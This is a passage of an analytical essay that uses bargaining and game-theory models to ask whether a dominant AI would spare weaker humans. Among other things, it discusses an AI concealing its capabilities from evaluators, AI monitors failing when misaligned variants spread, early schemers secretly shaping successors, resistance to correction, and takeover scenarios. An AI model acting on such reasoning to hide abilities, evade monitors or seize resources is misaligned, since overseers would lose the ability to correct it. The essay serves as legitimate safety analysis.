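Even when a mutually beneficial deal exists, humans may get a worse one. Suppose they can sustain their work on 5 percent of the resources and would keep only half their pre-AI payoff if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave them with that half, which takes only about 7.6 percent of the resources. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters and found that a mutually beneficial division was possible without the AI caring about humans in 62.3 percent of them, but the agreement provided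 one in only 36.8 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He also proved that the human share never rises when the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power or can do more damage to humans.

### Comparative advantage, competition and law

An AI that did every job better than people might still gain by leaving them some of the work, because it could then spend its time on the jobs where its lead was greatest. Economists call this comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith uses it to argue that many people could keep well-paid jobs, and Salib and Goldstein use it to explain why trade might continue for a long time.

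Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that human work is worth something to the AI. If human help accounts for 5 percent of the AI's full output, an AI that does not care about people will give up at most 5 percent of the resources for that help, but people need 20 percent. Smith himself concedes that an AI might gain by starving people if the energy that supports them could run more computers.

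Competition among AIs would raise the share of output that humans receive, but not above what their help adds. If the winning AI could produce 90 percent of its full output alone, the human share would be at most 10 percent. Competition among humans lowers that share. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

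Leverage therefore belongs to people who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. This group stays above its baseline until θ exceeds 0.92, even if the AI does not care about it at all. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline even when θ is only 0.5. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

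Legal rights similarly support trade only while the AI expects to gain more by continuing to trade than by breaking the rules. Laws could still protect humans after that, but only if they were enforced. Mohseni argues that enforcement would come from either another AI, whose care for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which he counts as a form of alignment.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

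Once humans have no leverage, the AI leaves them above their baseline only if it gives enough weight, α, to their payoff. To leave them a share of 0.2, a fully independent AI gives up 0.2κ of output, and humans gain a payoff of about 0.63. Under any bargaining rule, α must be at least 0.2κ/(0.2κ + 0.63). If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, this minimum rises to κ/(κ + 1.84), where 1.84 is humans' marginal payoff from resources at that share.

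| AI's capability | Minimum alignment under any rule | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The exact values depend on the units Mohseni uses for the two payoffs, so only the trend is meaningful. He found similar requirements for highly independent AIs under two standard bargaining rules other than Nash's.

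Training may also teach an AI to care about something that only partly tracks human welfare. If half of its measure of human welfare responds to real welfare and the other half is constant, an AI with an alignment of 0.982 bargains like one with an alignment of about 0.965. At a capability of 100, it would leave humans below their baseline.

People may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, and perhaps no amount of extra consumption would make up for losing it. Suppose the AI fully achieves its goal, humans with full control would correct it half the time, and they value control and consumption equally. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then need an alignment of at least 0.5 to leave humans above their baseline. If humans would correct it 90 percent of the time, the AI would need an alignment of about 0.64, because it has more to lose by accepting more effective oversight.

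### Problems during the transition

Humans might try to stop AI development while they still have leverage. Mohseni models this with two periods of bargaining. Between them, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI, and they do so if they expect the next agreement to be worse for them than the present one. Halting may leave both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but the AI cannot credibly promise to offer that deal later.

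Moderate alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's example, they occur in 65 percent of the later situations he considers if the AI has no alignment, and in 86 percent if its alignment is 0.8. The added alignment gives humans a better first agreement, so they have more to lose by continuing, but it is too weak to protect them afterwards. The halts disappear only when alignment rises above about 0.995. A binding promise could also prevent them, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforced it.

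Humans deciding when to halt an AI also need to know how capable it is. Suppose continued operation is worth 10 units to the AI, and evaluators catch it 40 percent of the time if it hides its abilities. It will hide them if the burden of doing so is less than 6 units. This applies to both aligned and misaligned AIs, provided that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such AIs are rare enough for humans to keep running the ones that look weak. Under these conditions, concealing its abilities does not by itself show that an AI is misaligned.

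Developers also copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the outcome depends on which variants spread. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave humans 20 percent of the resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned variants spread unless sanctions take at least 20 percent of their resources on average. If monitors take half the resources of every misaligned variant they catch, they have to catch at least 40 percent of these variants.

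Monitoring can fail if the monitors are AIs from the population they monitor. Suppose they catch 80 percent of offenders when all the AIs are aligned, but fewer as misaligned variants replace aligned ones. Misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than half the population, and take over if they make up more.

One well-aligned AI would not solve this problem. If several AIs each decide how much to give to humans, those that care most about humans give first, and the others can keep everything. The AIs that keep more also grow faster. If even one of them cares too little, the human share eventually falls until humans have no more than they had before AI.

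### Would an AI that needs nothing leave humans alone?

Humans' loss of leverage does not by itself give an AI a reason to attack them. Mohseni cites a 2024 essay on giving AIs freedom, in which Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that such an AI could leave humans alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. Humans would then lose nothing if talks failed, so the AI would in effect honour a boundary-based default.

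Mohseni's model does not show how likely the AI is to leave humans alone. The model takes humans' losses when talks fail as an input, so setting those losses to zero assumes that the AI leaves them alone. The model also has only one pool of resources, and a fully independent AI that loses nothing from conflict gets all of it when talks fail. Humans can keep what they had before AI only if the AI finds its resources somewhere else.

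If the AI wants what humans hold, it can hurt them without attacking, for example by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni compares humans in this position to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Another reply is that humans would need few resources. If AI made resources 1,000 times more productive in human hands, people could live as well as before on a thousandth of them. But a fully independent AI that neither cares about humans nor fears them would still lose output by leaving them that thousandth, so it would need some other reason to do so. Mohseni lists Eliezer Yudkowsky among the writers who had reached Mohseni's conclusion informally. The title of Yudkowsky's 2024 essay, *The sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, contradicts this reply.

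A little care might be enough if human needs shrink faster than the AI's use for resources grows. With human productivity at 1,000 and the AI's capability at 10, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need an alignment of only about 0.03. If its capability were also 1,000, it would need about 0.73. As long as the two rise together, the requirement stays at about 0.73 rather than approaching 1. Mohseni doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

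His claim that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans at the share they need. Researchers have often argued that resources help with almost any open-ended goal. This suggests that an AI would keep wanting more, but not that each extra unit would become more valuable to it as its abilities grew.

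Mohseni tested the premise by repeating his calculations for an AI whose goal does not become more valuable as its capability rises. This change reduced the share of cases requiring an alignment of 0.9 or more from about 42 percent to zero. But among AIs with high independence, high bargaining power and a strong ability to harm humans, the median requirement was still 0.511, down from 0.984.

An AI that could use only 80 percent of the resources would lose nothing by leaving humans the other 20 percent, and it would have a reason to do so if it cared about them even slightly. The weak have the same protection in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, where the strong can consume only a limited amount. But if variants that keep more resources spread faster, greedier variants would outcompete an AI with modest wants unless someone restrained them.

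## Reputation, repeated dealings and possible stronger rivals

A strong party that would gain by taking what a weak one has may still hold back if it would lose more later as a result. It might lose a trading partner, scare off other potential partners, or eventually be held to account by someone stronger. These reasons don't require the strong party to care about the weak one, but they may not apply to a dominant agent.

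### Trade that continues

In the running case, joint work earns the strong party 5 units, and an attack brings an expected profit of 17. Suppose the parties can work together every year, and an attack ends this for good, whether or not it succeeds. Let δ be the strong party's discount factor, so that a unit received next year is worth δ units to it today.

1. If it keeps trading, it gets 5 this year, the equivalent of 5δ next year, 5δ² the year after, and so on. The total is 5/(1 − δ).
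2. If it attacks now, it gets 17 and nothing afterwards.
3. Trading is at least as good if 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 17, which means that δ must be at least 12/17, or about 0.71.

The table repeats the calculation for less valuable trade and converts each discount factor into a yearly interest rate.

| Yearly value of trade to the strong party | Discount factor needed | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|
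| 5 | 0.71 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.6% |
| 0 | none is enough | none |

The interest rate matters because the strong party can invest seized units in its own projects. If those projects grow by 20 percent a year, it does better to attack unless trade earns it at least 2.8 units a year, and that threshold rises to 8.5 units if they double every year. A fast-growing party can therefore behave as if it were impatient, even if it cares a lot about the distant future.

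The strong party's patience also gives the weak party no lasting protection if the strong party expects trade to lose its value. With a discount factor (δ) above 0.71, it would rather trade this year and attack next year than attack now, because 5 + 17δ is more than 17. If it knows that the weak party's work will be useless to it in ten years, it trades for ten years and then attacks. An AI whose dependence on humans is falling would be in this position.

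The weak party also becomes a better target if it saves. If it keeps the 5 units it earns each year, and an attack would capture them too, the expected profit from attacking rises by 4.75 a year. A strong party with a discount factor of 0.9 would not attack if the weak party's holdings stayed at 20 units. If they grow by 5 a year, it does best to trade for 16 years and then attack, when the weak party holds 100 units. The weak party can avoid this by spending its earnings or keeping them out of reach.

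Smaller thefts are harder to prevent. If the strong party takes 3 units and then offers to work together as usual, the weak party still gains 5 by agreeing. If it refused for a year, the strong party would lose 5 units, making the theft unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.6, but the weak party would also lose 5. The folk theorems that Critch mentions allow equilibria in which the weak party would refuse, so the strong party never steals, and others in which the strong party takes something every year and the weak party puts up with it.

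### Reputations for restraint and for force

A strong party that deals with many others in turn may worry about its reputation even if it never meets the same party twice. But the best-known model of this describes a reputation for aggression. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson studied a chain store that faces a series of local competitors. Each competitor decides whether to open a shop in one of the store's towns. If one does, the store decides whether to start a price war, which would cost it more than sharing the market.

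If everybody knows the store's costs, it never fights. In the last town, it has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store is of a type that prefers to fight. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight early competitors, so that later ones will take it for the aggressive type. Most competitors foresee this and stay away.

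The same model applies to a strong party that tells a hundred weak ones, one after another, "Give me 15 or I will burn everything you have." Each weak party has 20. If it gives in, it keeps 5. If it refuses, it keeps either 20 or nothing, so it should refuse only if it thinks the chance of burning is below 75 percent. If each weak party initially sees a 1 percent chance that the strong party always carries out its threats, the first 84 give in. As in Abreu and Pearce's model, the strong party cannot bind itself to its threats, but a slight suspicion that it always carries them out serves the same purpose.

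Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but know what happened before. There is one action the long-lived player would most like to commit to publicly. If the opponents think there is even a small chance that it is a type that always takes this action, and it is very patient, it can secure nearly as much as it would by making the public commitment.

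This can also favour restraint. Suppose newcomers can stay out of the strong party's reach, and each decides whether to come and trade. A newcomer gains 5 if the strong party leaves its holdings alone and loses 20 on average if the strong party attacks, so it comes only if it thinks restraint is at least 80 percent likely. Suppose also that everyone can see each year whether the strong party was ready to attack, even if the newcomer stayed away.

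Whenever a newcomer stays away and the strong party turns out to have been peaceful, observers should multiply their estimated probability that it is always peaceful by at least 1.25. If they start at 1 percent, this can happen at most 20 times before the estimate passes 80 percent, after which every newcomer trades.

The reputation the strong party prefers therefore depends on whether the others can stay away. If they can, a reputation for restraint earns it 5 units from each of them, and a reputation for burning earns it nothing. If they are already within its reach, the demand backed by burning earns it 15 from each. A more patient strong party has a stronger reason to build a reputation, but it may be a reputation for taking.

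A reputation for force is also easier to keep, in one respect, than a reputation for treating others well. Fudenberg and Levine warned that their result has to change when the players move in turn, because observers may never see what the lasting player would have done. A threatener keeps its reputation without having to carry out the threat if everyone gives in, whereas a party that everyone distrusts and avoids gets no chance to show that it would have treated them well.

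### A ruler who limits theft

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why a conqueror might take less than everything. Roving bandits take whatever they find and move on, so people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect a share every year, and so gains when people produce more. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress bandits. People in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

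We can see how much this restraint is worth by supposing that the weak party would produce 20 units a year untaxed and 1 unit less for every 5 percentage points of tax, so that it produces nothing at 100 percent. The ruler collects the most by taking half. The weak party then produces 10 units and keeps 5, a quarter of what it would have with no tax.

Olson's ruler therefore does not accept a boundary-based default. It leaves people more of what they produce only if they would otherwise produce much less. Its restraint also depends on how likely it is to stay in power. For example, a ruler might be able to take either 5 units of a 10-unit harvest every year or all 10 units once, after which people would never produce anything for it again. If it discounts the future only because it might lose power, taking all 10 gives it more in expectation when its chance of keeping power from one year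 to the next is below one half. Olson likewise thought that an autocrat with no reason to consider the future would behave like a roving bandit.

### What a reputation needs

These pressures can restrain a strong party only if others can find out what it did. They learn little from a seizure that leaves no witnesses or records. Some observers must also have something to offer later, or the strong party has no reason to care what they think. The victims or third parties must also be able to respond, for example by withholding trade, hiding their goods or defending each other.

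These responses work best against a strong party that takes from others one at a time. Suppose twenty separate parties hold 1 unit each, and each earns the strong party 0.25 units a year through trade. Attacking one of them costs a twentieth of the usual 2 units, so the expected profit is 0.85 units. If only the victim stops trading, the strong party still needs a discount factor of about 0.71 to prefer trade. If all twenty stop, it would lose 5 units a year to gain 0.85 once, so it prefers trade however impatient it is. But if it can attack all twenty at once, its expected profit is again 17 units, nobody is left to stop trading, and the threshold returns to 0.71.

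A dominant agent may be able to do this. It would then have little reason to worry about its reputation among the parties it knows about, so any remaining reason would have to come from parties it does not know about.

### The chance of a stronger party

Let r be the chance that the strong party later meets a stronger rival that takes everything from those it does not spare. Let s be the chance that this rival spares parties that have never used superior force against weaker ones; it spares nobody else.

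- If the strong party accepts the boundary-based default, it gets 85. It keeps this if it meets no rival, or if it meets one that spares it.
- If it makes a binding threat to attack, it gets 103.5, as in Nash's game with threats. It keeps this only if it meets no rival.

A strong party that shows restraint therefore gives up 18.5 units if there is no rival. Restraint is worthwhile if r × s × 85 is greater than (1 − r) × 18.5, where r is the chance that there is a rival and s is the chance that the rival spares those with a clean record. If the rival always spares them, r must be above about 0.18. If it spares them only one time in ten, r must be above about 0.69. A strong party that cannot bind itself gets 97 by using its power, so it gives up 12 by showing restraint, and the thresholds for r fall to about 0.12 and 0.59.

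A hidden defender would deter an attack more effectively than a hidden conqueror, because it endangers only a party that attacks others. Suppose the strong party loses everything if its attack fails. Attacking is then worth 0.95 × 98 = 93.1 units to it, still more than the 85 it gets from peace. But the strong party would no longer have a reason to attack if it believed there was more than about a 9 percent chance that an unknown ally of the weak party would step in and destroy it.

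Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a similar comparison for AI systems. He argues that an AI's decision to attack depends on how what it expects from cooperation compares with what it expects from successful and failed aggression. An AI that might defeat humanity but is not confident it would is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. If people cannot build reliably safe AI, Shulman suggests building systems whose wants they could satisfy with few resources, and credibly promising to narrow the gap between what the AI would gain from peace and from victory.

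In the running case, an AI that would lose everything in a failed attack would accept 93.1 units to keep the peace, which leaves the weak party 16.9. If the AI would lose only 2 units in a failed attack, the weak party would keep 13. But the argument is weakest for a dominant agent, because it has little doubt that it would win.

### Rivals that reward other conduct

So far, we have assumed that the rival spares only parties with a clean record. It might also spare some that used their power, perhaps because it cares only about how useful they would be. Let u be the chance that it spares such a party. Restraint is then the better choice if r × (85s − 103.5u) is greater than (1 − r) × 18.5.

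| Chance that the rival spares a restrained party (s) | Chance that it spares a party that used its power (u) | Restraint pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 |

Even if a strong party is almost certain that it will meet a stronger one, it has no reason for restraint unless it also has some idea of what the stronger party wants and how much the stronger party knows about the first party's past.

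Later AI systems are the most concrete candidates, since an AI that dominates today might eventually meet a more capable one. The newcomer might show mercy because it could face stronger successors itself. Suppose all such systems follow the rule of leaving alone anyone with a clean record, and taking from a rule-breaker does not spoil a system's own record. Then s is 1 and u is 0, and the rule sustains itself as long as each system sees more than about an 18 percent chance of meeting a stronger one. But if each expects the others to take whatever they can, s is 0 and restraint brings no benefit. Both patterns are stable, and in either one, a system that knows it is the strongest has no reason to follow the rule.

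The first dominant AI might also prevent rivals from appearing. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because it would then have more resources for itself. Because humans are the most likely to build the next AI, which might be stronger, the first one could have a reason to control or eliminate them.

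A dominant AI would have less power over civilisations that already exist elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of a simulation or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite or one of many.

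The host might influence places it cannot reach. If a distant AI cares about what happens in the host's region, the host can base its actions there on how it predicts the AI will behave. The AI then has a prudential reason to follow the host's norms.

But nobody knows what those norms are. Bostrom expects a good cosmic citizen to cooperate broadly and to respect the host's interests, which might include the welfare of weak species. He also allows that members of the host might be in conflict or have no common norms. He lists different ways a cosmic order might weigh its members' wishes, including one in which "more powerful civilizations have more votes". Under such a rule, an AI could be a good citizen towards those more powerful than it while giving humans hardly any weight.

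Bostrom also gives moral reasons for restraint. For example, if other passengers in a sleeping compartment want the window open, you may have a reason to respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to close it. He notes that a superintelligence might act on such reasons only if it has moral motives. An AI that lacks them would respond only to what it expected the host to do.

### A simulated test

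A dominant AI might also suspect that its whole world is a test. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that this should lead many kinds of AI to spare humanity, and traces the idea back to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. His version is a plan for a future in which humans successfully build an AI that shares their aims and go on to control much of the universe:

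1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, realistic enough that a young AI cannot tell them from reality.
2. If an AI takes over a simulated world, they watch what it does.
3. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
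4. If it passes, they give it 10 real planets. If it fails, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that has taken over the real world cannot rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it gives up 1 planet in reality but gains 10 in a simulation. An AI that wants as many planets as possible therefore does better on average by sparing Earth if it puts the chance of being in such a simulation above 1 in 11.

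The number of planets that humans must give depends on the share q of civilisations like ours that succeed in building an AI that shares their aims. Each civilisation that succeeds must give at least (1 − q)/q planets in total, however it divides them among simulations, for each planet that the AI of every other civilisation gives up. If 1 percent succeed, that is 99 planets per Earth, which is trivial for a civilisation that controls many galaxies.

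One of Soares's objections rests on this. Soares suspects humanity's success or failure is already almost settled. If success required 75 lucky coin flips, the price would be about 4 × 10²² planets, and the survivors could hardly buy the others a single star even with everything they had. Matolcsi doubts the odds are so poor. He also argues that what matters is how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, and that we could count from 200 years ago instead of from today.

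Soares also argues that successful humans would not know what to offer, because they would not know which kind of AI had killed the others. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that in his plan the simulators can observe the AI and pay it in whatever it wants. Soares suggests that the simulators might prefer to use the resources for something else, and Matolcsi answers that only a few people need to pay and that he intends to be one of them.

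They agree that the method cannot secure a large share of the universe. Humans can offer an AI more than it gives up, and still gain from the trade, only if they ask for little. An AI that gave humans half the universe would expect at least as much in return, and few successful civilisations would give up that much. In the running case, the weak party's 20 units are a fifth of everything the two parties hold, so a simulated test would protect them much less well than it would protect a single planet.

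Matolcsi presents the plan as an offer, because most AIs would be glad that somebody had created the simulations. He proposes terms closer to a threat for an AI that cares only about its own survival. That AI would be sure to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human aims, would have an even chance if it only spared humanity, and would have at most a 25 percent chance if it did neither.

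The plan also protects less than a boundary-based default would. The AI takes over before the test of its restraint begins, and it keeps control of any technology that might threaten it or humanity. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over, but he accepts that an AI in a hurry might kill a great many, since a few planets matter little compared with the chance to rule the real universe. He would still give 2 planets to an AI that left only some people alive and free.

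### When restraint costs almost nothing

An AI that spares Earth may give up more than one planet, because using all of Earth as a factory might let it launch its first spacecraft sooner. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year and, allowing for competition from expanding alien civilisations, puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. If simulators offered one part in 10 million in return, sparing Earth would again be worthwhile if the AI saw at least about a 1 in 11 chance that it was in a simulation.

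Once an AI is well established, guarding against humans may take far fewer resources. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make humans extremely unlikely to cause serious trouble. The commenter concludes that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would then matter more than the resources an AI could gain by killing people.

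Possible rivals and simulators also matter more when the strong party gives up little by restraining itself. If using its power would gain it only 0.085 units, a thousandth of the 85 it already has, a 1 percent chance of meeting a rival is enough to justify restraint, even if that rival spares only one restrained party in ten and no unrestrained ones. But a small chance of a rival that favors unrestrained parties also matters more. As the potential gain approaches zero, the size of r stops mattering, and restraint is worthwhile only if s is greater than u.

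For a simulated test, this comparison depends on who runs simulations and why. A simulator might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals effectively, or for doing something that has nothing to do with humans. Soares sees no reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to its makers. Matolcsi answers that an AI on the verge of taking over would naturally think of the descendants of a civilisation like ours as possible simulators. He adds that descendants who shared human aims would have at least as much reason to simulate this moment as those who did not. He accepts that an AI might find so many other possible simulators that it ignored them all or tried to please one hostile to humans. He thinks this is unlikely but gives no estimate.

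The strong party's uncertainty may also disappear as it learns more. Bostrom points out that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation might not have. An AI that explored much of the universe and found nobody would lower its estimate of r, and one that could recognise a simulation would know when it was not in one. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to change its code before it becomes much more intelligent or better informed, and says it fails the test if it first tries to find out whether its world is real.

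## Commitments made before an agent knows its own power

An agent that already knows it is the strongest has little reason to bind itself. It might have chosen differently earlier, when it could not tell whether it would turn out strong or weak. If both sides had committed then to respecting boundaries, each would have given up some of the benefits of strength in return for protection if it turned out weak. Critch's appeal to a veil of ignorance relies on this kind of precommitment, in which an agent binds itself now to a later action that it might then prefer not to take.

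### Choosing without knowing one's position

The philosopher John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Harsanyi had used a similar idea in the 1950s, supposing that each person had an equal chance of occupying any position. He concluded that people would pick the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls thought they should not rely on probabilities, and would choose the arrangement whose worst position was better than the worst position in any other.

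Suppose an agent is equally likely to be either party in the running case. If the strong party always attacks, the agent gets 97 or 0, which averages 48.5. The boundary-based deal gives the agent 85 or 25, which averages 55. The coercive deal that a strong party can get with binding threats gives the agent 103.5 or 6.5, which also averages 55.

The deals tie because each divides the full 110 units, and an agent with an even chance of holding either position expects half the total however the parties divide it. If such an agent values every unit equally, it has a reason to avoid war, which wastes 13 units, but no reason to prefer boundaries to coercion.

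The tie disappears if the parties can choose how strong to become. If stronger parties get better terms, both have a reason to buy weapons before they meet. If each spent 3 units on weapons, the coercive deal would average only 52. Even this agent would then prefer a rule that ignored power, as long as the parties spent less on weapons under it.

It also disappears if the agent values an extra unit more when it has little. A common model sets utility equal to the square root of what the agent holds. For the same two settlements, the boundary-based deal then gives an average utility of 7.11, and the coercive deal gives 6.36. Compared with the coercive deal, boundaries raise the agent's utility by about 2.45 if it turns out weak and lower it by about 0.95 if it turns out strong. The agent therefore prefers boundaries unless it thinks it is more than about 72 percent likely to be the strong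 party.

But an agent that worries about ending up weak could do better still by agreeing to share everything equally. The table compares average utilities, again using square roots.

| Chance of being the strong party | Equal split (55 and 55) | Boundary-based deal (85 and 25) | Coercive deal (103.5 and 6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.42 | 6.05 | 4.46 |
| 50% | 7.42 | 7.11 | 6.36 |
| 65% | 7.42 | 7.74 | 7.51 |
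| 90% | 7.42 | 8.80 | 9.41 |

The boundary-based deal is the best of these only if the agent puts its chance of being strong between about 57 and 72 percent. If it thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak, it would choose the equal split, as would anyone following Rawls's rule. An agent behind the veil therefore has reason to insure itself against being weak, and boundaries provide only part of that insurance.

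A defender of boundaries could reply that an equal split requires much more of the strong party, which would have to hand over 25 of its own 80 units, while a commitment to respect boundaries only requires a party to leave something alone. An equal split would also give both parties less reason to produce anything, since half of whatever each made would go to the other.

### The updateless route

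Imagining a choice behind a veil of ignorance does not by itself give a strong agent a motive to honour that choice. Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is an attempt to supply one. An updateless agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen earlier, even when doing so now leaves it worse off.

In a standard example called counterfactual mugging, a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have given it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying brings you nothing now, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

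A strong agent in the running case is like someone whose coin landed tails. It gives up 18.5 units, accepting 85 instead of 103.5, because it might have been the weak party. Whether this was a good policy depends on how likely the agent thought it was to be weak before it knew its power. An agent that values all units equally would choose this policy only if it had thought it was more likely to be weak than strong.

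### Whether an AI is ever in the dark

Early in its development, an AI may well be uncertain how much power it will have. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. If such a system thought it had a 1 percent chance of being the strong party in the running case, a boundary-based rule would be worth on average about 18 units more to it than a coercive one.

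A different system from the one that made the commitment would probably have to keep it. Redwood Research expects more capable successors, perhaps with different goals, to replace an early AI. The early AI could try to make its successors share its goals, but it would have to do in secret what its own developers had failed to do. It has the best reason to make the commitment, but it therefore has little ability to bind the successors that will have the power to break it. Developers could train the same restraint into every model, but the restraint would then depend on their training, regardless of what the model would have agreed to.

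Even if a single agent starts out ignorant of its power and later becomes powerful, the argument depends on which of its earlier estimates counts. Suppose an AI adopts updateless reasoning only after it has worked out that it is 90 percent likely to dominate. It would then commit to coercion, based on the figures in the table. It could reach a different answer by reasoning from an earlier point, when it knew less, but the theory needs a reason for choosing that point.

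Two agents may also disagree about their chances. If each believes it is 80 percent likely to be the strong one, both will refuse a boundary-based rule, although they cannot both be right. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same obstacle in the game of Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither sees any benefit in tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Asking the drivers what they expect may not help, because each can strengthen their position by claiming certainty that the other will swerve.

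### Matching commitments

So far, the agent has assumed that if it makes a commitment, the other side will make a similar one. The next table shows the agent's average utility without that assumption, at even odds and using square roots as before.

| | The other would respect boundaries if strong | The other would coerce if strong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would respect boundaries if strong | 7.11 | 5.88 |
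| The agent would coerce if strong | 7.59 | 6.36 |

Two agents deciding whether to give up coercion before they know their own power face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by keeping its freedom to coerce, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both gave it up. An unconditional commitment to respect boundaries is therefore a mistake unless it affects what the other agent does.

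A conditional commitment could solve this. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code, cooperates if the two programs are identical, and otherwise defects. Both players then cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. Agents behind the veil could similarly promise to respect boundaries only if the other side had made the same promise.

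Requiring identical code makes the arrangement fragile, because a program written slightly differently would trigger punishment even if it behaved the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on later work by Caspar Oesterheld to make programs that cooperate more flexibly. They also let the programs reveal private information conditionally. In their example, a country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where to launch a sneak attack. With a conditional program, the country can admit inspectors only if its rival's program commits the rival to the agreed settlement.

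They prove that players with these abilities can reach any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure even if the others punished it. But in their model, the players already know their own strength when they choose their programs. In the running case, a strong party that can attack no matter what the weak one does can secure 97, so the boundary-based deal, which gives it 85, is not one of these outcomes. If the weak party could destroy its own 20 units in response to an attack, the strong party could secure only 80, and both the boundary-based deal and the coercive one would be possible. Conditional commitments can prevent waste, and agents that adopt them before learning their strength can also use them to support boundaries. But these commitments add little protection against a strong party that already knows its strength.

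DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities, and present their model as an upper limit on what transparent agents could achieve.

### Commitment races

If an agent's commitments can change what others do, it may want to make them before the others make theirs. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the others do. An agent counts as committing first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Kokotajlo writes that becoming updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once", so agents have a reason to become updateless early, perhaps before they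 have thought enough about the commitments.

He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into war.

The same thing could happen to two agents that both commit to respecting boundaries. Suppose each will fight rather than accept less than what it considers its fair share. The weak party uses present holdings as the baseline and insists on 25 units. The strong party uses what each would have alone, claims the 6 units that the weak party gets from using the strong party's road, and insists on 91. Together they demand 116 units when there are only 110, so they fight. An early commitment therefore has to specify where the boundaries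 lie, or at least allow for honest disagreement about them.

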